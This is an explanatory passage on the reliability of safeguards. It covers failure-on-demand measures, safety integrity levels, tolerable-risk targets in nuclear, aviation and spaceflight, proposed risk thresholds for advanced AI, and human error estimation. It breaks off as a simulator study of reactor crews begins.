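# The reliability of human oversight, regulation and fail-safes in high-stakes technology

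## How the reliability of a safeguard is measured

Nuclear reactors, airliners, offshore oil wells, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause large-scale harm, and the people who run them rely on safeguards to prevent it. A safeguard is anything people put in place to prevent an accident or limit its harm. It may be a person who monitors the system and can step in, a rule and the authority that enforces it, or a device that acts automatically when something goes wrong. None of these works every time, so engineers use a small set of measures to describe how often each one fails.

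In a chemical plant with a single pressurised vessel, an operator watches a pressure gauge and can shut off the feed if the reading climbs too far. An inspector visits once a year to check that the plant follows the rules and that its safety equipment works. A relief valve on top of the vessel opens at a set pressure and lets gas out before the vessel bursts. *Functional Safety* (2003), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the process industries, defines a protection layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk, whether a machine or a human starts the response, and lists the relief valve as an example. The inspector fits this definition less neatly, because an inspector does not stop a pressure surge but does affect the condition of the valve when the surge comes.

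### Risk and demand

The IEC defines risk as the combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. For financial losses, multiplying the two gives the expected loss. If the pressure in the vessel exceeds the safe limit once every ten years and a burst costs $50 million, the expected loss without a safeguard is $5 million a year.

Each of those pressure surges is a demand, an occasion when a safeguard must act. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the safeguard does not work when a demand comes. The rate of bursts is the rate of demands times the PFD. If the relief valve has a PFD of 1 in 100, that is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 bursts a year, or one every thousand years on average. The expected loss falls to $50,000 a year. This is the residual risk, the risk left after counting every safeguard.

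For deaths and injuries, companies mostly don't multiply likelihood by severity. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer describes the usual practice. Assessors place each risk on a grid, with likelihood in factors of ten along one side and classes of injury along the other. They state likelihood per year so that the entries are comparable. The grid separates frequent small harms from rare enormous ones, even when their expected losses are the same.

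Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, define PFD both as the average probability that a safety function cannot respond and as the average share of time for which it is out of action. The second definition is more useful for calculation. The two agree if demands arrive independently of the device's state, so a valve that is out of action 1% of the time will then miss 1% of demands. In the paper's example, a PFD of 0.0027 amounts to about 118 hours out of action in five years.

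The corresponding figure for the operator is the human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. When a human action is part of an automatic safety system, IEC requires designers to include the reliability of that action in the calculation.

### Safeguards that work all the time

Some safeguards operate continuously. The computers that move an airliner's control surfaces, for example, work throughout the flight, and their failure creates danger even if nothing else goes wrong. The natural measure for such safeguards is the number of dangerous failures per hour of operation, abbreviated PFH. The abbreviation once stood for a probability, but the IEC dictionary entry *average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour* defines it as an average frequency. Rausand and Lundteigen show in *Calculation of PFH* that the PFH of a single device with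 a constant failure rate equals that rate.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with a separate scale for each measure. The bands below are from Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*.

| Level | Rarely used: average PFD | The same, as failures per demand | Often or continuously used: dangerous failures per hour |
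|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

"Rarely used" means no more than one demand a year and no more than two demands for every test of the device. The hourly figures look far stricter than the others mostly because the units are different. A year has 8,760 hours, so a safeguard that faces one demand a year and fails one time in ten lets through an accident about once in 90,000 hours, which is close to the weak end of the hourly scale. The strong end is one dangerous failure in a billion hours of continuous running, or about 114,000 years.

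The committee behind the standard did not publish its reasons for choosing these numbers. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, offers a plausible reconstruction: a function that fails more than once in ten demands hardly counts as a safeguard, nobody could collect enough evidence to support a claim below 1 in 100,000, and the data are too uncertain for steps much finer than a factor of ten. The bands date from an edition of 2010 or earlier and still apply. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date.

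Strictly, safety integrity levels (SILs) apply only to electrical and electronic systems. The standards class a spring-loaded relief valve as "other technology", so it has no SIL, but an engineer can still compare its probability of failure on demand with the SIL scale.

### Evident and hidden failures

A flat tyre on a moving car is an evident failure because the driver notices within seconds, while a flat spare is a hidden failure that the driver may discover only after another tyre has gone flat. MIRI's engineer uses this comparison to make the general point that faults in equipment needed only in an emergency go unnoticed in normal operation. If the valve that should cut off fuel to a malfunctioning furnace sticks open, the result is a deadly fire instead of an expensive shutdown.

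Standards combine this distinction with a second one, between dangerous and safe failures. A dangerous failure stops the safeguard from acting, while a safe failure makes it act when there is no need. A relief valve that leaks or opens too early reduces production, but the vessel does not burst. A relief valve that has rusted shut is dangerous, and it looks the same as a working one. The classification depends on what the safeguard is meant to do. Lundteigen notes that a valve's failure to close is dangerous where safety requires it to close and safe where safety requires it to open.

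Designers can make some dangerous hidden faults either detectable or safe. They can add a self-check that raises an alarm, or make the device fail-safe, so that likely faults leave the plant in a safe state. For example, a relay that needs power to keep the plant running will shut it down if the power fails. Faults that remain hidden show up only when the safeguard is needed or in a proof test, in which someone deliberately triggers the safeguard to check that it still works.

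### The average PFD of a tested device

How unreliable a hidden fault makes a safeguard depends on how often the fault arises and how long it stays. Write λ for the rate of dangerous hidden failures per hour and τ for the hours between proof tests. If λ is constant, a valve that was in order at the last test has failed by t hours later with probability

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt,

where the approximation is good as long as λt is well below 0.1. The probability starts at zero after a test, climbs in almost a straight line to λτ, and returns to zero when the next test reveals any fault and someone repairs it. The PFD is the average over that interval:

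PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2.

The factor of a half arises because a failure is equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval.

If a valve has one dangerous failure per million hours, a rate Lundteigen treats as typical, and is tested once a year, then λτ is 0.000001 × 8,760 = 0.00876. The PFD is about 0.0044, or 1 in 230, which is in the SIL 2 band. The valve is therefore out of action for an average of 38 hours a year. In most years it works throughout, but roughly once in 114 years it fails and stays out of action for several months.

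The same valve has a PFD of about 0.0004 (SIL 3) if it is tested every month and about 0.04 (SIL 1) if it is tested once in ten years. The PFD therefore depends on the maintenance as well as the device, and a manufacturer who quotes a SIL for a valve without a test interval has left out part of the calculation.

The PFD also depends on how reliably the inspector detects faults. Suppose the yearly test catches a stuck valve only half the time, and each test is independent of the others. A fault then goes undetected for an extra year on average, which raises the mean from half a year to a year and a half. The PFD triples to 0.013, and the plant drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1 even though no equipment has changed.

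The formula leaves out some other things that matter in practice:

- Repair takes time. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a safety valve in a subsea well that fails 8 times per million hours, gets a test every six months and needs a month for repair because a rig has to come. If the well keeps producing in the meantime, the wait adds 0.0058 to a PFD of about 0.018.
- Few safeguards are a single part. An automatic shutdown needs a sensor, a computer and a valve, and if any one of them fails the function fails, so their PFDs add up. With Lundteigen's illustrative rates of 1, 0.1 and 3 failures per million hours, one of each and a yearly test, the total is 0.018. The valve accounts for nearly three quarters of it. (Engineers often install duplicates, which helps to the extent that the duplicates do not fail together.)
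- The failure rate may not be constant. New equipment fails more often because of defects in manufacture and installation, and old equipment because of wear. The formula describes the years in between.

The largest doubt concerns the failure rate, λ. A single valve's record provides little information about its failure rate because faults are rare. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that, at two failures per million hours and one test a year, it takes about 56 years for a test to find the first fault in one valve, while a site with 25 such valves finds one about every two years. Analysts therefore pool records from many sites. For one Norwegian handbook, equipment experts and operating staff reviewed some thirty thousand maintenance notifications and work orders by hand, according to the research organisation SINTEF.

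It is not obvious which failures to count. A smoke detector in the wrong place may never detect smoke, although nothing in it has broken. IEC calls such failures systematic because they follow from a mistake in design, installation or procedure, and holds that they can't be quantified statistically because the events that cause them are unpredictable. Lundteigen argues that plants rarely remove such mistakes completely, so the failures recur with some randomness. She says analysts do include them in their failure rates, where they probably contribute more than wear does, but manufacturers leave them out. If she is right, the failure rate on a manufacturer's certificate will usually be too low for a valve installed in a plant, and a probability of failure on demand (PFD) based on it will be too low by the same factor.

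### How small risks accumulate

A relief valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD) can be used to estimate how often the vessel bursts. Pressure surges often begin with a fault in the ordinary control system. Unless that system itself meets the safety standard, IEC does not let designers assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours. That rate gives 0.088 demands on the valve a year. A valve with a PFD of 0.0044 fails on about one demand in 230, which means one burst in about 2,600 years. If the operator also catches three surges in four, independently of the valve (a large assumption), the yearly chance of a burst is close to 1 in 10,000.

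Is that small? It depends on how many plants and years one has in view. If p is the chance in one year, the chance of getting through that year without an accident is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n such years is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one accident is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 in 10,000 per year, a single plant has about a 1% chance of a burst over a century. Over 10,000 plant-years, which is 500 plants running for 20 years, the average is one burst, but the chance of at least one is 63% because some periods of that length contain two or three. A regulator responsible for all 500 plants should therefore expect a burst within a career, even though the manager of any one plant can reasonably expect never to see one.

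The same formula applies to demands. If each of a hundred plants faces one pressure surge and relies on a valve with a PFD of 0.0044, the chance that at least one valve fails is about 36%. Both uses of the formula require independent trials. If all the plants buy valves from the same bad batch, the average number of accidents is the same as for independent valves with the same PFD, but the accidents come in clusters.

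### Reliability and safety

All of these measures concern reliability, which means performing as required, for a stated time and under stated conditions. The IEC defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. A relief valve can have an excellent PFD and open at exactly the specified pressure, yet still be unsafe because it releases toxic gas over a walkway where people are working. The fault is in what the designers required of the valve, so testing it against the specification will not reveal the problem.

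A safeguard can also fail without causing harm. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) describe a reactor vessel whose temperature sensor shows a false spike. The safety function should respond by opening a relief valve and starting emergency cooling. If it does not, it has failed, even though the reactor was never in danger. They use the case to show that "safety integrity" measures the reliability of a safety function rather than safety itself.

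The distinction between reliability and safety has carried over to AI. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used ideas from safety engineering to assess AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or placing orders. They score whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with disturbances and can predict when it is likely to fail, and they average these scores into one figure for reliability. They score safety separately, by multiplying the probability that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, then subtracting the result from one. This relies on the traditional product of frequency and consequence, so it too can give the same score to rare disasters and more frequent minor harms. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always with the gravest consequences,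 scores 0.99, and so does an agent that breaks one in 4% of tasks with only minor consequences, which their scale weights at 0.25. Because averages hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard constraint.

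## How required reliability rises with possible damage

A relief valve that fails on one demand in 230 may be good enough if a burst would only cost money, and far too unreliable if it would kill everyone on the site. To find out how good a safeguard has to be, engineers work backwards from the accident. They choose a tolerable frequency, the highest yearly rate of that accident that a regulator or operator will accept, and divide it by the yearly rate of demands. The result is the probability of failure on demand (PFD) that all the safeguards against the accident must reach together:

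required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ demand rate.

### A worked target

Suppose an accident would kill 100 people, the regulator will tolerate it once in a million years, and a fault that could start it occurs once a decade. The required probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.000001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. That is the strictest figure on the scale of safety integrity levels (SILs). A single valve that has one dangerous hidden failure per million hours would have to be tested every 20 hours to reach it. Designers would normally use several safeguards instead. Two that each fail once in 100 demands and a third that fails once in 10 would be enough, provided they fail independently.

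*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) compares the numerical criteria that nuclear regulators and operators use in more than a dozen countries. The Canadian criteria allow a reactor to fail to shut down on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands, and allow large radioactive releases from failed shutdowns less than once in 10 million reactor-years. If a reactor needs one emergency shutdown a year and fails at the maximum allowed rate, no more than 1 in 100 failed shutdowns can lead to a large release.

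If the accident would kill 1,000 people, the regulator could lower the tolerable frequency in proportion to the number of deaths or to the square of that number.

| Deaths | Rule for the tolerable frequency | Tolerable frequency per year | Required PFD | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Starting point | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | Falls in proportion to deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.0001 |
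| 1,000 | Falls with the square of deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |

The proportional rule keeps the expected number of deaths constant, while the square rule cuts it by a factor of ten. Both require a PFD beyond the SIL scale. The single valve would need a test every two hours under the proportional rule and every 12 minutes under the square rule, so a single valve is not enough. The operator could also halve the rate of demands, which would double the allowed PFD, or move people away from the site, which would reduce the deaths.

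### Frequency-number curves

Sites face accidents of many sizes. A frequency-number curve, or FN-curve, plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Both axes rise in factors of ten. For example, one kind of accident at a site might kill 5 people once in 1,000 years, another might kill 50 once in 10,000 years and a third might kill 500 once in 100,000 years. The site's curve would then pass through about 1 in 900 a year at 5 deaths, 1 in 9,100 at 50 deaths and 1 in 100,000 at 500 deaths.

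*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2001, proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The site in the example meets this limit, which gives one point on a graph of frequency against deaths. Judging the site's 500-death accident, which has an estimated frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, requires drawing a line through that point. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it is 1 in 50,000 a year at 500 deaths, and the site passes again. If it falls with the square of the number of deaths, it is 1 in 500,000 a year, and the accident is five times too frequent.

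The Dutch nuclear regulator's limit falls with the square of the number of deaths. According to Gordon and colleagues, the regulator limits the yearly chance of killing n people outside the plant to 0.001/n² for n above 10, which is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. At 50 deaths the limit is 1 in 2.5 million, 500 times stricter than HSE's figure for a chemical works. Dam and flood engineers draw similar charts. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of safety targets, lists one that the US Bureau of Reclamation uses for dams and another that sets Dutch flood-protection targets for 2050.

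HSE's point is based on a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. After improvements there, government ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. The number therefore comes from one government's judgement about one place, with no deeper calculation behind it. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

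### Extra aversion to large accidents

The argument against making the line fall faster than in proportion to deaths is that more people would die, though in smaller accidents. Under the square rule, preventing one expected death in a 1,000-death accident counts as much as preventing ten in 100-death accidents, so a regulator who spends a fixed budget by that rule will, on average, save fewer lives. HSE concedes that nobody agrees on how to weight different kinds of death when adding up such risks.

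Those who favour the steeper line can answer that the death count stands in for other damage. One accident that kills 1,000 people may empty a town or bring down an industry when ten accidents that each kill 100 would not. According to legal guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, which covers British sites with large stocks of dangerous substances, decisions about precautions should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Regulators can also count the other damage directly. Canada defines a large release as one that forces people to relocate for the long term, whether or not anyone dies. Counting the damage directly seems better where possible, because it does not require a death to count for more when others die at the same time.

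A steeper line can also provide a margin for error, since estimates for the largest accidents are based on the least data. But that margin should depend on how uncertain the estimate is, and the square of the number of deaths is a poor measure of that uncertainty.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, an operator that meets the limit must also make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) by adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the operator must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. If the risk is very low, following up-to-date good practice may be enough. In between, the operator has to make a specific case that no further precautions are reasonable.

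HSE puts the upper limit on any one person's annual risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and regards 1 in a million as very low. It presents these as guidelines, and says the upper limits rarely matter because most industries do much better. American oil companies seem to work to a similar scale. MIRI's reliability engineer estimates that the highest risk a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year.

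If only deaths count, the cost test justifies little spending to prevent rare accidents. In the worked example, 100 deaths once in a million years is 0.0001 deaths a year. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, with higher values for risks that people particularly fear, so eliminating the accident would be worth £100 a year. Even if the operator had to spend ten times the benefit, it would spend only £1,000 a year on precautions. By the same calculation, eliminating a 50-death accident at HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year would be worth £10,000 a year. A regulator who insists on once in a million years for 100 deaths therefore asks for far more than this calculation would justify, and must be counting other losses or giving extra weight to large accidents.

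### Targets in use

The reactor targets below come from Gordon and colleagues. The aircraft figure comes from *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. The spaceflight figure comes from NASA's inspector general, as reported in Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026). Core damage means severe damage to a reactor's fuel, and a large release means that much of the resulting radioactivity escapes.

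| What the number covers | Target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Any one failure condition in an airliner's systems that would kill two or more people | About 1 in a billion per flight hour, or less | Guidance on meeting a binding rule |
| Core damage, United States | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Objective |
| Core damage, Switzerland, existing plants | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Legal limit, with an objective ten times stricter |
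| Core damage, France, new plants, excluding malicious acts | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Limit |
| Core damage, Netherlands | 1 in a million per reactor-year | Limit |
| Large early release, United States | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Objective |
| Large release, Japan | 1 in a million per reactor-year | Objective |
| Large release, Finland | 1 in 2 million per reactor-year | Limit for new plants, objective for existing ones |
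| Accident killing 100 people, British nuclear site | 1 in 100,000 a year, with an aim of 1 in 10 million | Targets that guide the regulator's decisions |
| Accident killing 50 or more, major British industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year | Guideline for the limit of tolerability |
| Loss of the crew, first two Artemis moon landings | 1 in 30 per mission | NASA's own threshold |

The numbers are hard to compare because they measure different things. The aircraft figure applies to each failure condition separately, and an airliner can have many of them. If 400 reactors only just met the American objective, there would be one case of core damage every 25 years on average. At the Dutch limit, there would be one every 2,500 years. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria.

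The aircraft figure came from the accident rate at the time, not from a judgement about how many deaths are tolerable. When the British aviation authority certified Concorde in the 1960s, severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and the authority estimated that the aircraft's systems caused 10% of them. It therefore allowed systems to cause one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. The authority later assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, so each could occur once per billion flight hours. The same figure applies to an airliner with 20 people on board and to one with 500, so the required reliability does not rise further once a failure could kill two people.

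The FAA adds that the figure is not an accident-rate goal, and that meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, with rare exceptions. Over the past two decades, the United States has averaged about one fatal airline accident per 20 million flight hours from all causes, half the rate the British authority allowed for failures of aircraft systems alone. The accident figure comes from *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of advanced AI.

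The American reactor targets also do not depend on how many people an accident would kill. They are based on two health objectives, which say that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of accidental death and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. The NRC (1997), the US nuclear regulator, described the core damage figure as subsidiary to these objectives. The objectives are the same for a plant beside a city as for one in a desert, and NRC policy treats them as "goals", not limits.

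Crewed spaceflight has by far the weakest target in the table, mainly because the people at risk are volunteers who know the danger. Apollo crews faced odds of about 1 in 10 and space shuttle crews about 1 in 70, according to Spaceflight Now. MIRI's engineer gives NASA's limit for a single mission as 1 in 270, but the threshold for the first Artemis landings is about 1 in 30. People on the ground have not volunteered, and *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives the American limit for the most exposed member of the public as one in a million per launch, more than 30,000 times stricter than the Artemis threshold.

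### Damage without precedent

Regulators set these targets for accidents that leave most of the world unharmed. If the lines in the worked example are extended to an accident that kills all eight billion people, the tolerable frequency is 1 in 80 trillion per year under the proportional rule and about 1 in 6 × 10²¹ per year under the square rule. The universe is about 14 billion years old, and nobody could show that a technology meets either target.

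The risk to one person gives a more usable limit. If an event would kill everyone, its yearly probability is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it. HSE's limit for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. By that standard, an extinction risk above 1 in 10,000 a year would be intolerable even if the number of deaths were ignored. Giving any weight to the other eight billion people, or to future generations, makes the limit stricter.

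The best-known limit for a risk of this kind dates from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Some of its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and kill all life on Earth. Before they did the calculations, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly decided that he would leave the project if the chance turned out to exceed three in a million. The online companion to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies presents this story as an example of proper caution.

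Compton's limit is strict or lax depending on the comparison. For one person, a three-in-a-million chance of death is close to the yearly risk that HSE regards as very low. But about 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so the limit allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The proportional rule from the worked example would have allowed a risk of about 1 in 23 trillion a year, which is about 70 million times lower. Compton was also weighing the chance of igniting the atmosphere against the chance that Germany would get the bomb first. Three in a million is therefore the risk one scientist would accept for a very large benefit, which makes it doubtful as a general limit on extinction risk.

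### Proposed limits for advanced AI

AI companies mostly set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model must have extra safeguards, rather than stating a tolerable frequency of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, described the more direct approach of stating how much risk is too much. They considered such risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. For example, a risk threshold might bar an AI system from raising the likelihood of a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

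The companies had not adopted the idea by the end of 2025. OpenAI's framework counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no probabilities attached to the framework's risk tolerances. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no numerical thresholds in Anthropic's criteria for its safeguards either. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), capability thresholds mainly reflect whether a harm is possible and often leave out outside factors that affect how likely it is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlined a scheme in which developers estimate the risk and regulators compare it with a preset tolerance.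 The researchers deliberately left the tolerance to policymakers.

California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law sets a maximum frequency for such events, so nobody can calculate how reliable the safeguards need to be. HSE also chose 50 deaths, but it added a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year.

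*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn the statutory figure into such a requirement for cyberattacks. For each route of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success, with and without AI. The difference is the harm that AI adds. The paper starts from worldwide cyber damage of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under its central assumptions, public access to a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, restrictions on access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

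Treated as a PFD, 1.5% is in the SIL 1 band, the least demanding of the four. The comparison is imperfect because attackers look for weak points in access controls, unlike the pressure surges that act on a valve. The 1.5% is also only illustrative. Anterola and colleagues chose the success rates and exposure factors themselves, and they compare a yearly total with a legal figure for a single incident.

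The trigger they propose does not depend on the dollar figures. Extra safeguards would apply once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. To avoid reacting to one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval they specify, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. For biological weapons, which could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

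People who want a stricter approach to extinction risk have mostly turned to Compton's limit. MIRI's engineer compares it with a 2023 survey of AI experts, in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. The lower figure is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, though that could include disasters that people survive.

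These estimates rest on arguments about how advanced AI will behave, because there are no past cases to count, and they could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. If 5% is a hundred times too high, the risk is still about 170 times Compton's limit. Spread over fifty years, 5% is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times what HSE would tolerate for an individual member of the public. If 5% is a hundred times too high, the yearly risk would be a tenth of HSE's limit, though still above the level that HSE regards as very low.

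### Whether unlimited damage requires zero risk

If the tolerable frequency falls as the damage rises, unlimited damage seems to require a frequency of zero, and therefore safeguards with a PFD of zero. Regulators have accepted something close to this. HSE holds that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". The Czech and Dutch criteria for new reactors require large early releases to be "practically eliminated". Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine such absolute requirements with probabilities.

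The usual objection is that refusing a risk also has downsides. HSE estimates that electricity exposes each person to about a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, and points out that electricity saves many more lives than it takes. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly concedes that looser and cheaper safety rules for flying might save lives overall, because more people would fly instead of driving.

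A short calculation shows how far this objection goes. Let L be the loss from the catastrophe, p its probability if a project goes ahead, q the probability of an equally bad catastrophe if it does not, and B the other benefits that people would forgo. Going ahead has the lower expected cost if pL < qL + B, that is, if

p < q + B/L.

As L grows, B/L shrinks towards zero, so ordinary benefits justify less risk. If a technology would save 10 million lives and L is the eight billion people now alive, B/L is 1 in 800. If L also includes future generations a thousand times as numerous, B/L is about 1 in 800,000. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether future people count. MIRI's engineer leaves both this question and the benefits of AI out of the comparison. HSE treats a risk above its upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons.

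The risk of not going ahead, q, does not shrink as the possible damage, L, grows. For unlimited damage, the tolerable risk is therefore q, which is zero only if refusing the project is perfectly safe. For Compton, q included the danger of a German atomic bomb. For advanced AI, much of the disagreement is about the size of q. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that q is very small because humanity faces no looming threat that only superintelligence could avert. Someone who expects AI to prevent a deadly pandemic would put q higher. Since a developer can also wait, q should cover only the danger during the delay, and the risk of going ahead now, p, should be compared with the lower risk that a later attempt might carry.

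Competition can raise q nearly to p. A developer that stops does little to reduce the danger if a rival will build the same system just as dangerously, so each can justify going ahead by pointing to the other. Both would be safer if they stopped together, which is why MIRI's engineer recommends an international ban on superintelligence. The engineer guesses, very roughly, that a ban would cut the risk by a factor of ten to a hundred, and that heavy investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of ten. Together, these would reduce a 5% risk to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000. Even the lower risk is about 17 times Compton's limit.

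## How reliably people watch machines and step in

Safety analysts typically start by assuming that a trained operator in an emergency has between a 1 in 10 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an error, depending mostly on how many minutes the operator has to act. They rarely assume a chance close to 1 in 100,000, the limit Canada sets for failed reactor shutdowns.

### The steps of an intervention

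An operator who watches the pressure gauge on a chemical vessel has to notice that the reading is climbing, work out why, decide to shut off the feed, and do it before the vessel bursts. IDHEAS-ECA, the US nuclear regulator's method for analysing human actions, divides an action into the same four steps (detection, understanding, decision-making and execution) and adds coordination between teams.

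A failure at any step defeats the whole intervention, so the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄),

where each p is the chance of failing at that step after getting through the earlier ones. An operator who gets through each of the four steps 93% of the time stops only three pressure surges in four. To fail no more than once in 100 surges, the operator can fail at each step only about once in 400. Improving one step also does little good if another is weak. Someone who misreads the cause half the time will fail at least half the time, however quickly they can reach the valve.

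Every step of an intervention has to fit into the same few minutes. Drawing on accident reports and expert workshops, Johnsen and Park (2025) concluded in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that people can need 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. If a pressure vessel would burst after eight minutes, for example, even an operator who makes no mistakes may be too late.

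### Estimating human error

The best-known way to estimate human error probabilities is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst splits a task into small actions, looks up a nominal error probability for each, adjusts it for the conditions and combines the results. For example, an operator ticking off each item on a short checklist has a nominal chance of about 1 in 1,000 of skipping any given item.

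Stress raises these figures. For step-by-step work, THERP doubles the error probability under a heavy workload. If operators feel they are in danger, it multiplies the probability by five for skilled operators and by ten for novices. For diagnosis under that kind of threat, it instead uses fixed error probabilities of 1 in 4 for skilled operators and 1 in 2 for novices.

In less extreme conditions, THERP makes the chance of a failed diagnosis depend mainly on time. Its nominal values for a control-room team facing one abnormal event are:

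| Minutes available for diagnosis | Chance that the team fails to diagnose the event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Certain |
| 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 |

According to the curve, each extra ten minutes between 10 and 30 minutes makes the team ten times more reliable. A designer who slows an accident enough to give the team 30 minutes instead of 10 therefore improves its estimated reliability by a factor of 100, more than most changes to training or procedures could. But the curve came largely from expert judgement, and nobody had timed enough crews in real emergencies to check it.

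SPAR-H, a simpler method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, starts from just two numbers: 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst multiplies the relevant one by up to eight factors, which include time, stress, complexity, training and the quality of the instruments. For a diagnosis, barely adequate time multiplies the figure by 10 and extreme stress by 5, so a crew with both problems has an error probability of 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5. If the instruments are also misleading, the analyst multiplies by another 50 and gets 25, which is not a probability. For cases with three or more adverse factors, SPAR-H therefore uses

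P = NM / (N(M − 1) + 1),

where N is the nominal value and M is the product of the multipliers. With N = 0.01 and M = 2,500, P is 0.96. The crew will almost certainly fail.

### Estimates compared with real crews

In the NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study*, fourteen licensed crews dealt with accidents in a research reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Each kind of accident had an easy version and a hard one. Without seeing the results, thirteen teams of analysts predicted how often the crews would fail.

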